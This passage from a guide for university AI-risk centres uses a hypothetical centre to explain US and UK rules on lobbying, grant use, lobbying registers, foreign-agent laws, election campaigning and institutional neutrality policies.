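Manny cites figures showing that 12,795 charities, under 2% of those eligible, had made the election by autumn 2009. She blames the complexity of the rules. The figures cover charities of every size and do not separate out universities, but large universities have a better reason than complexity not to make it.

The ceiling stops rising at $1 million, which applies once an organisation spends $17 million a year. Many universities spend that much early in their financial year. For a university that spends $6 billion, $1 million is less than 0.02% of its budget. That sum would have to cover all its lobbying on bills about student aid, research funding and hospital payments, and Larkfield would be competing for a share. The grass-roots ceiling would be $250,000 for all departments combined. Under the default test, 3% of the same budget would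 be $180 million. A sensible lawyer would not advise a university to spend that much on lobbying, but the comparison shows how much room it would give up by making the election. A centre can't make the election for itself, because it is not a separate organisation.

A university that stays with the default test loses the benefit of the precise definitions in the 501(h) rules, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application of the expenditure test to expenditures to influence legislation*, the default test operates without regard to those rules. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), which explain how charities report lobbying on their annual return, define lobbying more broadly. A charity without the 501(h) election is generally lobbying if it contacts legislators, or urges the public to contact them, for the purpose of proposing, supporting or opposing legislation,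 or if it "advocates the adoption or rejection of legislation". A newsletter article that praises a bill without asking readers to do anything could therefore count.

Research and invited testimony are still fairly safe under the default test. The general regulation on charities distinguishes nonpartisan research from campaigning, and the IRS held in a 1970 ruling that a charity that testifies at a legislative committee's official request is not attempting to influence legislation. Larkfield's university can sensibly use the 501(h) exceptions as a guide, though they don't guarantee the same result under the default test.

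For such a university, the amounts hardly matter. Larkfield's $12,000 write-in drive would be about 0.0002% of a $6 billion budget, and no court has called a share anywhere near that small substantial. In practice, the restrictions on the director come from the university's duty to report its lobbying and its wish to control what people say in its name.

### Clearance inside a university

A private university files one annual return for all its departments and centres. If it has not made the election, it must describe in detail its attempts to influence legislation, including those that cost nothing. The IRS's examples include letters to legislators, calls, meetings, press releases and rallies. As the Congressional Research Service notes in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, the return is public, so a journalist or a hostile legislator can read it.

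The university therefore has to track each centre's lobbying. At large universities this is usually the job of a government relations office, which also represents the university in Washington and the state capital. The office typically wants to hear from staff before they contact legislators in the university's name, and it collects the hours and costs for the return. If a centre sends a letter about a bill without telling the office, the return will be incomplete, and the university may end up with two conflicting positions on the same bill.

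Larkfield's director should send the office the text, the bill's name or number, the list of recipients, an estimate of staff time and the source of the money. The source matters because federal grant money generally may not pay for lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations*. For invited testimony, the director should attach the committee's letter. The office may need to do little more than keep a copy, but it will want to know in advance if a director plans to criticise a senator who chairs a committee on research funding.

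The government relations office may well refuse the bill letter for reasons unrelated to tax. The university may have decided to stay out of the dispute over federal and state AI laws, or it may be asking the same legislators to protect its research budget. The director can still write to Congress as a citizen, and the tax rules do not require the office to approve personal letters.

### Public universities

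State universities fall into two overlapping groups. The American Council on Education, in *Tax-Exempt Status of Colleges and Universities* (2025), says most public and private universities are exempt under section 501(c)(3). The Association of American Universities adds that a public university can qualify if it is a separately organised educational body, has no regulatory power and is not an integral part of the state government. Many others pay no federal income tax because they are governmental bodies.

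If a state university holds 501(c)(3) status, the "substantial part" test applies to it in the same way. If its tax exemption rests only on being part of the state, the federal limit on charities' lobbying does not apply. State law may still restrict the use of public money or staff time for lobbying, and the governing board may allow only a few officials to contact the legislature. Many public universities don't have to file the federal return on which private universities describe their lobbying.

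### Penalties

A charity that has made the election pays a 25% tax if it goes over a ceiling, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. The tax applies to the larger of the total and grass-roots overruns. Suppose the $5 million non-profit spends $420,000 on lobbying in a year, including $150,000 on grass-roots work. It is $20,000 over its total ceiling and $50,000 over its grass-roots ceiling, so it pays 25% of $50,000, or $12,500.

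The non-profit generally loses its exemption only if its spending exceeds 150% of either ceiling, added up over four years. If its budget stays the same each year, the limits are $2.4 million for all lobbying and $600,000 for grass-roots work. Spending $160,000 a year on grass-roots campaigns would pass the second limit in the fourth year, even with total lobbying far below its ceiling.

The default test is harsher and much less predictable. A charity can lose its exemption after one year of excessive lobbying, and it then owes tax on all its income and a further 5% on its lobbying expenditure. Managers who agreed to the spending, knowing that it would probably lead to this result, may jointly owe another 5%. A charity that loses its status in this way generally can't become a 501(c)(4) organisation instead. These penalties are a serious danger to a small advocacy charity that hasn't made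 the election. A university that spends billions of dollars on teaching, research and medical care is very unlikely to lobby enough to trigger them.

A university's exemption can be threatened for other reasons. In April 2025, after Harvard rejected the Trump administration's demands over its governance, hiring and admissions, the President suggested that it should lose its exemption and pay tax as a political body. On 2 May he announced that the government would revoke the exemption. Federal law makes it a crime for a president to ask the IRS to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer. To revoke an exemption properly, the IRS has to examine the organisation and give its reasons, and the organisation can appeal and go to court. By the end of 2025 the IRS had not announced a revocation.

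The dispute had nothing to do with how much Harvard lobbied. The best-known university to lose its exemption, Bob Jones University in South Carolina, lost it over racially discriminatory rules, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1983. Even so, a threat to an exemption worth hundreds of millions of dollars can make administrators nervous about any letter that irritates the White House, such as one backing mandatory licences. If the university refuses for that reason, the director should ask it to say so, because it would be untrue to say that the tax rules forbid the letter.

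## Checking grant terms, lobbying registers and election rules

A letter that complies with charity law or tax law can still break another rule. The grant that funds its author may forbid lobbying, or election rules may restrict the letter because a vote is near. Some advocacy must also be recorded on a public register. Different authorities set these rules and define their terms differently, so approval under one does not guarantee approval under the others.

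### What a federal grant may pay for

Section 200.450 of the Uniform Guidance, the US government's rules on what federal grants may pay for, bars universities and other non-profits from charging lobbying to a grant. The ban covers attempts to influence the introduction, amendment or passage of federal and state legislation, appeals to the public to join a letter-writing campaign, and spending on elections. It also covers analysing a bill or attending a hearing if done to prepare for lobbying.

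Unlike the tax rules, the grant rule has no exception for small amounts, so Larkfield's university can't charge a grant for even one hour of a researcher's work on the bill letter.

The Guidance adopts the tax code's main exceptions, including the one for nonpartisan research. A grant can pay for a fair study that ends by supporting a bill, as long as the study is part of the project that the agency agreed to fund. It can also pay for factual testimony about the funded work if the university has a documented request. A request from the university's own senator or that senator's staff is enough, whereas the tax exception requires one from the committee as a whole. Travel can be charged to the grant only if the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee asked in writing for testimony at a scheduled hearing.

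The Byrd Amendment of 1989 also bars universities from using federal money to pay anyone to influence officials or members of Congress over the award of a grant or contract. Universities must certify that they comply for grants above $100,000. The amendment would cover a consultant Larkfield hired to lobby for its next grant, but not a letter about the FRONTIER Act.

Neither rule stops a university from lobbying with other money. But Congress bars 501(c)(4) organisations that lobby from receiving any federal grants. A centre that moves its campaigning into such an organisation would therefore need to keep its federally funded research out of it.

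President Trump made the consequences of a mistake more serious in August 2025. In Executive Order 14332, he directed agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants, and directed the budget office to revise the Uniform Guidance so that agencies could end grants that no longer served agency priorities. Later that month, in a presidential memorandum, he ordered the Attorney General to investigate whether grantees were illegally spending federal money on lobbying or partisan politics. Neither document changed the definition of lobbying, but a centre that campaigns for mandatory licences, which the administration opposes, might now lose a grant even if its accounts are in order.

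### Splitting one researcher's time

Most centres run into trouble with salaries, because one person often works on several grants and the payroll system splits their pay by a fixed formula. Suppose a Larkfield researcher costs $9,600 a month for 160 hours, or $60 an hour. The university charges 60% of her monthly cost to a federal grant and 40% to a foundation's research grant. In March she spends 12 hours on the bill letter and the write-in page, which neither grant covers.

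| Work in March | Hours | Charge under the fixed formula | Correct charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal project | 92 | $5,760 | $5,520 |
| Foundation project | 56 | $3,840 | $3,360 |
| Lobbying, paid from unrestricted donations | 12 | $0 | $720 |
| Total | 160 | $9,600 | $9,600 |

The formula would have overcharged the federal grant by $240 and the foundation by $480. The university can use a formula for interim charges, but it has to correct them to match the work she did. It must also exclude lobbying costs from the overheads it recovers from the government, so the office that supports the write-in drive needs its own line in the accounts.

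The Guidance doesn't require an employee to keep special time logs for lobbying if she spends no more than 25% of her paid hours on it in a month, provided the university has not materially misstated its costs in the previous five years. She spends 7.5%, well below that limit. A dated note of the 12 hours is still worth keeping, because it takes a minute to write and an auditor will ask about that time. If the letter is part of her job, doing it at night and calling it voluntary doesn't solve the problem.

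### Foundation grants

Private foundations face their own tax on lobbying. Kindell and Reilly's *Election Year Issues*, another IRS training text, traces the tax to 1969, when Congress also taxed foundations that spend money to influence a particular election. The initial rate was 10% of the spending and is now 20%. A foundation that does not correct the mistake owes a further tax of 100%.

A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. Even an oral understanding counts as earmarking. A grant for a specific project must also be no larger than the non-lobbying part of the project's budget. If Larkfield's licensing project costs $200,000, including $30,000 for lobbying, one foundation can safely give up to $170,000 that year.

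General support is more flexible because the charity decides how to spend it. However, many foundations ban all lobbying in their grant letters, although the law does not require this, and a university that agrees to the ban must comply. Larkfield's director should ask the programme officer to remove the clause before the university signs. Small donations without conditions are the safest way to fund the bill letter.

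### The British dispute over grants

In February 2016 the Cabinet Office announced a clause that would bar recipients from using government grants to try to influence Parliament, government or political parties. Ministers wanted to stop public money from being used to lobby government, a practice that the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, had criticised for years. The clause was so broad that it could have stopped a scientist on a public grant from telling a minister what her research meant for policy.

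Universities and charities protested. In April the science minister, Jo Johnson, said the clause would not apply to the research councils, the national academies or the body that then funded English universities. The Cabinet Office paused the whole plan about a week later and replaced it with new grant standards in December.

The standards forbid "paid for lobbying", whether by an outside firm or by the recipient's own staff, but recipients may give evidence to select committees, answer relevant consultations, and offer independent, evidence-based advice in line with the aims of the grant. Larkfield could therefore use a departmental grant for its committee evidence, but it should pay for the bill letter from another source. The 2016 assurance was a ministerial statement, not a contract, so a centre with a grant from a research council (now part of UK Research and Innovation) should follow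 the terms of the award.

### Lobbying registers

The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organisation to register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold since January 2025. An employee counts as a lobbyist if she makes more than one lobbying contact with covered federal officials and spends at least 20% of her working time on lobbying over three months, or about 96 hours. Larkfield's researcher, at 12 hours a month, would not meet the 20% test.

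The university itself registers. Most large research universities are already registered because they employ government relations staff, and their quarterly reports must include a fair estimate of all their federal lobbying costs. Larkfield's director therefore has to report her lobbying hours to the government relations office even though she is not a lobbyist. State universities are not exempt, because the Act's exception for public officials does not cover employees of colleges and universities.

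Testimony to a committee, answers to an official's specific questions and material published for the general public don't count as lobbying contacts. The write-in drive could be grass-roots lobbying for tax purposes without involving a lobbying contact under this Act. States have their own registers with lower thresholds. In New York, an organisation generally has to register once it expects to spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying, so the American Larkfield should check before it starts writing to state officials there.

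The UK register of consultant lobbyists covers only businesses that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments) on their behalf. University staff who lobby for their own employer do not have to register. An academic who writes to ministers for an AI company through a private consultancy might have to, unless lobbying is only incidental to the consultancy's business.

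Scotland's lobbying register covers in-house staff, but only for spoken contact, face to face or by video, with members of the Scottish Parliament (MSPs), ministers and a few senior officials. A Scottish university centre would not have to register a letter about a bill, but if its director made the same case to an MSP over coffee, the university would probably have to report the conversation. Replying to an MSP's request for information or views is exempt.

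The UK-wide Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Anyone directed by a foreign power to influence British politics must register the arrangement within 28 days. A stricter tier, which initially covered Russia and Iran, applies to almost any activity those states direct. "Foreign power" means a state, its public bodies or a governing party, so a gift from an American foundation does not trigger the scheme. A grant from a foreign ministry triggers it only if it comes with an instruction, such as a condition that Larkfield press British ministers to sign a treaty.

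### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

The equivalent American law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, is much broader. It applies to people who act in the United States for a "foreign principal", which can be a foreign company or association as well as a government. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that on a literal reading the Act could require think tanks and universities to register.

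In November 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Attorney General arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). GovAI began as a research group at Oxford and is now an independent British non-profit that works on AI policy. Cruz cited its replies to federal consultations, its appearance at a Senate forum on AI, its staff's lobbying in Washington and a San Francisco conference it was running with Britain's AI Safety Institute. He asked the Justice Department for any registration records and correspondence by 12 December.

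GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). The Justice Department had not commented when FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy* appeared, and it does not seem to have announced any outcome since. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 11 new research scholars, so the episode did not stop its work.

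Cruz's letter does not show that GovAI was an agent of the British government. An agent has to act at a principal's request, direction or control, or get much of its money from the principal, and working with a government institute does not by itself meet either condition. Cruz could more easily have argued that GovAI itself was the foreign principal and that its American branch, which he called a shell with a "virtual office", was the agent.

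That argument matters for British universities because it would make the English Larkfield a foreign principal, and a colleague it pays to lobby in Washington its agent. The Act exempts people who do only scholarly or scientific work, and according to Cruz, the Justice Department advised in 2023 that any political activity forfeits the exemption. But a centre's lobbyist can often use another exemption, because an agent of a private foreign body who properly registers under the Lobbying Disclosure Act need not also register as a foreign agent. A centre should take American legal advice before hiring anyone to lobby in the United States.

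The risk of prosecution under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is low but hard to predict. In February 2025 the Attorney General limited criminal charges to cases resembling traditional espionage, but the Justice Department's later advisory opinions have narrowed important exemptions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. The department also plans a final rule that would widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

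In September 2026 the department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, even at demonstrations, must notify the government. The journalist Ken Klippenstein thinks the warning was aimed at critics of AI (*Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, 2026). His evidence is mainly timing, since President Trump had begun calling opposition to AI a Chinese conspiracy two days earlier. The warning named no protest. A centre with foreign funding should still keep the grant agreements that show nobody told it what to say.

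### The American ban on election campaigning

A 501(c)(3) university may do a limited amount of lobbying, but it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, from town council to the presidency. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added the ban to a tax bill in 1954, and the Senate accepted it without debate.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), two churches that challenged the ban in court joined the government in asking a Texas judge to approve a settlement that would have stopped the IRS from enforcing the ban against the churches. The judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because he had no power to grant the request, and the churches appealed. The Justice Department has largely taken their side (Accounting Today's *DOJ sides with churches in political speech case* (2026)), and the appeal court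 had not ruled by late September. This does not help universities, because the proposed settlement covered only the two churches and the IRS's planned guidance concerns religious organisations.

Penalties for campaigning are usually light. The IRS can charge a tax of 10% of what the charity spent on it, rising to 100% if the charity does not correct the violation, and can revoke the exemption. The IRS (2008) found campaign intervention in over two-thirds of the organisations it had examined since 2004, but mostly issued warnings and proposed revocation only "in a few egregious cases". Between 2010 and 2017 it investigated 205 charities over campaigning, a tiny share of all charities.

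Statements about policy are hard to judge when they also help or hurt a candidate. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) gives seven factors for judging such statements, along with 21 worked examples. No single factor is decisive, and a message can identify a candidate without using a name, for instance through a photograph or a distinctive part of the candidate's platform.

### Praising the RAISE Act during its sponsor's campaign

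Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June 2026. Another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, beat him by 39% to 35% (Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026)). Bores's campaign concentrated on reining in AI companies, and super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, put $27 million into the race, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

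Suppose that on 9 June the American Larkfield had posted on its website: "New York's RAISE Act is a model for the country, and we thank Alex Bores for his courage in sponsoring it." In the closest IRS example, "University O" ran a newspaper advertisement urging voters to tell a senator facing a primary to back a pending bill on college places. The IRS found the advertisement lawful.

| IRS factor | University O's advertisement | Larkfield's post |
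|---|---|---|
| Identifies a candidate | Yes | Yes |
| Approves or disapproves of the candidate's position | Yes, it disapproves | Yes, it approves |
| Appears close to an election | Yes | Yes, two weeks before |
| Mentions voting in an election | No | No |
| Concerns an issue that distinguishes the candidates | No | Yes |
| Belongs to a continuing series on the issue | Not stated | No |
| Follows the timing of a non-electoral event | Yes, a scheduled Senate vote | No, the governor had signed the Act in December |

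Larkfield's post would probably be campaign intervention. University O's advocacy was not, because the bill was about to come to a vote and education was not an issue in the election. In June, the RAISE Act was not about to come to a vote, and it was an issue in the election.

Deleting Bores's name would have helped but might not have been enough, because he was so closely associated with the Act that many readers in his district would have taken praise for it as praise for him. Adding "remember this when you vote" would have been much riskier. In another IRS example, a charity's director names no candidate but supports mass transit, a leading issue in a local race, and tells her audience to use their power at the polls. The IRS treats her speech as campaign intervention. Thanking Governor Kathy Hochul for signing the Act would have been no safer, since she was seeking re-election and had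 endorsed Lasher.

Even in June, a long-planned study comparing the New York and California laws would have been much easier to defend if the centre published such work regularly and the press release left out the candidates. Larkfield could also have waited until Bores was out of the race, when praise for the Act would no longer have helped him win an election, unless he was standing for another office. In November New York began registering large AI developers under the Act (AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026)), so Larkfield could have issued a statement about the new register after the election and in response to a government event.

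Inviting Bores to lecture on his law in May would also have needed care. A charity may invite a candidate as an expert or office-holder, but it must choose him solely for reasons other than his candidacy, and nobody may mention the campaign. It would be hard to show that his candidacy played no part when the lecture's subject was the main theme of his campaign. The alternative was a forum for all the candidates, with an independent panel asking about a broad range of issues, not just AI.

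Larkfield's director could have endorsed Bores personally. The IRS allows a campaign advertisement to list a hospital's chief executive by name and title, marked as for identification only, because the hospital neither pays for nor publishes the advertisement. But when a university president endorses a candidate in his alumni newsletter column, the university has intervened in the campaign, even if he pays for the page himself.

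These questions will come up more often. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. A centre can no longer assume that AI policy is too obscure to distinguish the candidates, so it should check their platforms before publishing anything about a bill's sponsor who is running for office.

### Elections in Britain

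Charity law stops British universities from supporting a party or candidate. Once an election has been called, the Charity Commission's *Charities, Elections and Referendums* gives more detailed guidance for England and Wales. Larkfield could set out each party's policy on frontier AI, but it could not explicitly compare them with its own views or tell people how to vote. If a party asked to mention the centre in its manifesto, the centre would have to refuse. An employee who works on the centre's campaigns and stands as a candidate must tell the university, which should consider the conflict of interest.

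Charities across the UK must also comply with electoral law, which is separate from charity law. McCarthy Etherington and Murdoch (2023) point out in *Campaigning, Political Activity and Election Guide for Charities* that activity permitted by charity law can still have consequences under election law, depending on its content, tone and timing. The rules mainly concern material that the centre puts before the public and that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how they vote. An organisation that plans to spend more than £10,000 on such material during the regulated period must first notify the Electoral Commission.

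The regulated period for a general election is the 12 months before polling day. Because a prime minister can call an election at short notice, the rules can cover money a centre spent before anyone knew an election was coming. Staff costs count, and so can spending by partners in a joint campaign.

The £10,000 limit applies to the university as a whole. Suppose Larkfield spends £8,000 on a website listing the candidates who have promised to support Sobel's bill, and another department spends £4,000 on a guide that scores candidates on student fees. Together they have spent £12,000, and the university should have notified the Electoral Commission before going over the limit. Larkfield's list might also break charity law if it looked like a recommendation. The centre could instead publish an explanation of the bill that named no candidates, or ask all of them for their views and publish the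 answers without scores or comment.

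## Applying an institutional neutrality policy to an AI risk centre

The university could refuse to send Larkfield's bill letter even if the letter satisfied its lawyers, its tax office and the foundation that pays for the staff time. Many universities have decided that, as institutions, they will not take sides on contested public questions that don't directly affect their own work. Most call this institutional neutrality, though some prefer "institutional restraint". In Britain and at private American universities the policy is voluntary, so the governing body can change it or make an exception. Several American states have imposed neutrality on their public universities by law.

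Policies differ most on whether they bind only the president and other senior officers or also the director of a small centre, so a director has to read her own university's text. Knowing the argument behind it will make it easier to understand, because many universities took their principles from the same short document.

### The Kalven Report and its critics

In February 1967, during the protests over the Vietnam War, the president of the University of Chicago asked a committee of seven professors, chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven, for a statement on the university's role in political and social action. The committee's *Kalven Report* (1967) has become the standard defence of institutional neutrality. The American Association of University Professors responds to it at length in *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), which concludes that academic freedom neither requires neutrality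 nor rules it out.

The committee began with the university's mission, which it defined as discovering, improving and passing on knowledge. It thought a good university would upset people, as Socrates did, by questioning society's values and proposing new social arrangements. But individual professors and students would do the criticising, and the university would be "the home and sponsor of critics" but not a critic itself.

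The AAUP objects that the committee considered only individuals and overlooked the value of academics speaking together, as a department or a whole faculty. A defender of neutrality can answer that academics don't need the university's name to speak together. If 40 AI researchers sign an open letter, they speak collectively without committing anyone who declined to sign. But the letter lacks the authority of an official one, and a centre usually wants to use its letterhead for that authority.

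The committee's central premise was that a university censures the minority when it takes a position by majority vote. It argued that a university is a community only for teaching and research, so it can't insist that its members agree about social policy. The committee saw no way for a university to reach a collective view without inhibiting "that full freedom of dissent on which it thrives".

Following the legal scholar Robert Post, the AAUP treats the effect of institutional statements on dissenters as an empirical question. It argues that the effect will vary with the subject, the wording and how well the university protects people who disagree. It doubts that a university known for protecting academic freedom would stifle climate research merely by selling its shares in fossil fuel companies and explaining why. It also points out that the Kalven Report was itself a collective position,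 from which one committee member publicly dissented in part.

Defenders of neutrality worry most about staff without secure jobs. In *Institutional Neutrality and the Kalven Report*, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, argues that people on short contracts will censor themselves when they know what administrators think. FIRE cites investigations and non-renewals it has seen, but it doesn't compare universities that issue statements with those that don't. The AAUP has not made this comparison either, so neither side has measured the effect.

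The premise is more convincing for a small centre than for a whole university. Brian Leiter, a Chicago law professor quoted on the blog of his colleague Coyne, a biologist, argues that an untenured academic might ignore the provost's opinions but would be warier of her own department's. The AAUP accepts that the pressure to conform is likely to be far greater in a department, and recommends safeguards such as anonymous votes. Anonymity won't protect anyone in a centre as small as Larkfield. If the staff vote nine to one for the bill letter, everyone will guess that the dissenter was the postdoc who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated, and the director decides whether to renew her contract.

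The committee also thought a university's prestige and influence came from its integrity and intellectual competence, not its wealth or contacts, and that the university shouldn't let itself become "a second-rate political force". Noah Feldman, who co-chaired the group that wrote Harvard's policy, made a similar point to the Harvard Gazette (2024), saying that the university's expertise lies in its scholarship and that announcing an official position adds nothing to the truth.

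The case for neutrality is stronger when a president comments on a foreign war than when specialists speak about their own subject. The AAUP argues that a ban on departmental statements may deprive society of the collective voice of the people who know most about a subject. That argument would support an AI centre that wanted to warn Congress that a bill's definition of "frontier model" would miss the most dangerous systems. It gives less support to endorsing a bill, which also involves judgements about how much risk to accept and who should bear the harms and expense. Experts on AI disagree about those judgements, as they did over SB 1047, and a centre's collective view depends partly on whom it chose to hire.

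The committee allowed an exception when society, or part of it, threatens the university's mission and its values of free inquiry, in which case the university has an obligation to defend itself. The committee had in mind cases such as Chicago's defence of academic freedom in the Broyles Bill inquiry (an Illinois investigation of alleged communism in the 1940s) and its opposition to a disclaimer affidavit that Congress attached to student aid in 1958.

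The AAUP argues that this exception undermines the claim that a university can't act collectively without endangering itself, and that choosing when to speak expresses a view of what the mission is. The committee had a partial answer, because it claimed only "a heavy presumption" against taking positions and admitted that applying it would not be easy, but somebody still has to decide which threats count.

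Universities can't avoid acting as institutions when they own property, accept money, award honours or join organisations. The committee thought that in exceptional cases these activities might conflict so badly with social values that the university should assess the consequences carefully. The economist George Stigler, the dissenting member, rejected this exception. He wanted the university to behave honourably as an employer and owner but never to use its corporate activities to promote political values. The AAUP, by contrast, argues that no investment decision is neutral.

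A neutrality policy that covers only statements is awkward for a centre that studies AI companies, because it doesn't apply to the university's contracts. A university could buy one company's chatbot for all its students and take the company's research money, then cite neutrality when the centre wants to send a letter supporting a law that the company opposes. This doesn't give the centre a right to send the letter, but the centre can reasonably ask the university to publish what it receives from AI companies.

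### What neutrality leaves open

A university can be nonpartisan without being neutral. Nonpartisanship means staying out of contests between parties and candidates, which the law requires of charities in Britain and 501(c)(3) organisations in the United States. A Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act together, so a university that endorsed it last August, outside any election campaign, could have called itself nonpartisan. It would still have broken a neutrality policy by taking a side on contested legislation.

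Balance in research or teaching depends on how fairly the author treats the evidence, which is a separate question from whether the university has taken a position. A professor at a neutral university can publish, under her own name, a fierce, one-sided essay in favour of a pause. A centre's fair analysis of the same question could still breach the policy if its last line committed the university to supporting a bill.

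A neutral university can still host debate on public issues, and its academics remain free to take sides. The Kalven committee thought a university had an obligation to provide a forum for searching discussion of such issues. Under Harvard's guidance on its "Institutional Voice Principles", hosting an academic conference or inviting a speaker is not an official statement. A dean who cancelled Larkfield's public debate on superintelligence "because we are neutral" would have misunderstood the policy.

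### How many universities have adopted it

*The Rising Tide of Statement Neutrality in Higher Education* (Arnold, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known count of neutrality policies. It found that at least 148 institutions had one at the end of 2024, 144 in the United States and four in Canada. Only eight had one before the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, which led to campus protests and pressure on universities to comment on the war. The report was written for Heterodox Academy, a membership organisation that promotes open inquiry and viewpoint diversity.

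Heterodox Academy had publicly urged universities to adopt neutrality in February 2024, so it was counting the results of its own campaign. It relied on news reports and tips from members, and it counted each campus separately, including 15 in North Carolina with the same adoption date. Public institutions make up 115 of the 148, and in 27 cases the policy reflected state law. The total is therefore a fair measure of how many institutions have a policy, but it overstates how many debated and chose one.

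FIRE, which joined the same campaign, keeps a narrower list, *Adoptions of an Official Position of Institutional Neutrality*. It includes only policies substantially similar to Chicago's and counts a whole state system once. The list had 41 entries by September 2025, of which 29 date from 2024 and only six from the first nine months of 2025, so adoption seems to have slowed. Heterodox Academy continues to update the dataset behind its own count, but the headline figure in its *Institutional Statement Neutrality Database* is still the one for the end of 2024.

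Arnold and colleagues found that 72% of institutional neutrality policies apply to institutional leaders, 51% to faculty speaking in an official capacity, and 29% to academic subunits such as departments and research institutes. The 29% is a minimum, because they counted only policies that cover subunits explicitly, and an administration can read a general policy as binding its centres too.

In Britain, Alumni for Free Speech's *Institutional Neutrality* (2026) found a formal, public commitment to neutrality at 32 of 175 universities, or 18.3%. (Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace 'political neutrality'* (2026) gave the number of universities as 178.) The group searched free speech codes and then other published policies, and counted a commitment in either. It found commitments at seven of the 24 large research universities in the Russell Group, compared with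 three in January 2024. The earlier figure came from a different campaign group, so part of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

A month earlier, *Not taking sides* (Greatrix, 2026), a law firm's guide for universities, had put the British total in single figures. Greatrix was probably counting universities that had published a separate statement on neutrality, whereas the alumni group also accepted a sentence in a longer code. An English university may therefore have a neutrality rule even if its website has no "neutrality policy".

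Alumni for Free Speech is also a campaigner. It plans to rank universities on free speech and to treat late adopters of neutrality as less serious about free speech. It argues that neutrality reduces the legal risk of suppressing dissent, and cites the fine that the Office for Students imposed on Sussex, which the High Court has since quashed. The Open University is a better example of that risk. In 2024 an employment tribunal found it liable for harassment of and discrimination against Jo Phoenix, a gender-critical professor, after it failed to protect her for fear of seeming to support her beliefs. But the failure to protect her was the university's main one, and a rule against official statements alone wouldn't have corrected it.

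### Comparing Harvard, California and Dartmouth

Readers of a neutrality policy should check whom it binds, which subjects it covers and what exceptions it allows, because small differences in wording can determine whether a centre may write to a legislator.

Harvard's policy is the strictest of these three on centres. Its guidance applies to anyone in an administrative or academic leadership role, expressly including directors of programmes, centres, institutes and clinics. A director's announcement on the centre's website counts as an official statement. Under the guidance, university leaders should speak on matters that affect Harvard's "core function", such as admissions, faculty hiring, academic freedom and public support for research.

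Harvard's guidance does not count matters within a unit's own expertise as part of its core function, which rules out the argument an AI centre would most like to use for taking positions on AI policy. Its examples of statements to avoid are the School of Public Health endorsing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and the economics department taking a position on tax cuts. An AI centre that endorsed an AI bill would be doing much the same.

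Harvard accepts that some centres exist to turn knowledge into action. They may continue their ordinary academic work, including "policy advocacy and recommendations in white papers or reports", if it reflects or links to evidence-based academic work. They shouldn't rely on assertion alone or on other groups holding the same view. A centre could therefore publish a long study that recommends licensing, but a one-page endorsement of a licensing bill would be hard to defend.

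The University of California Regents took a different approach in *Regents Policy 4408* (2024), which mainly regulates how and where academic units publish their opinions. UC Santa Cruz's *UC Regents Policy 4408 on Public and Discretionary Statements by Academic Units* explains that the policy covers centres, laboratories and institutes. A unit should keep "discretionary" statements, roughly those outside its day-to-day business, off its main homepage. It may put them on a separate page with disclaimers if it has followed its procedures for agreeing them, according to UC Riverside's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

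Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, would therefore have more room to publish a collective opinion than a similar centre at Harvard. The University of California's Academic Senate had wanted even more freedom. In 2022 it approved guidance that used "should" rather than "must" and encouraged departments to invite minority statements, as LAist's *UC moves to limit where academic departments post opinions* reported. FIRE reasonably leaves the university off its list, because a rule about where units post their opinions is not neutrality in Chicago's sense. Permission to post on a separate page does not include permission to lobby, so a centre would still need to consult the government relations office before sending its statement to Congress.

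Dartmouth's policy falls between the two. *Institutional Restraint*, in force since December 2024, applies the principle of restraint to departments, programmes, centres and institutes. But it recognises academic units as "loci of specialized scholarly expertise", which gives an AI centre an argument that it couldn't use at Harvard. The centre would still have no authority to speak for the college, because only the trustees and five senior officers or their delegates can do that. Its director should ask the provost's office, which is responsible for the policy, what counts as a unit's expertise and what procedure a unit has to follow.

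| | Harvard | University of California | Dartmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers centres? | Yes, and names their directors | Yes, with laboratories and institutes | Yes, with departments and institutes |
| Does the centre's expertise help? | Not with official positions, but evidence-based reports may recommend policies | The rule mainly concerns procedure and placement | Possibly, because the policy recognises units' expertise |
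| Centre's website | The director should not post her own statement of position | Separate page with disclaimers, not the main homepage | Ask the provost's office |
| Director as an individual expert | Free to speak, making clear that she does so as an individual | Free to speak, making clear that she does so as an individual | Free to speak and cite her title, with a disclaimer |

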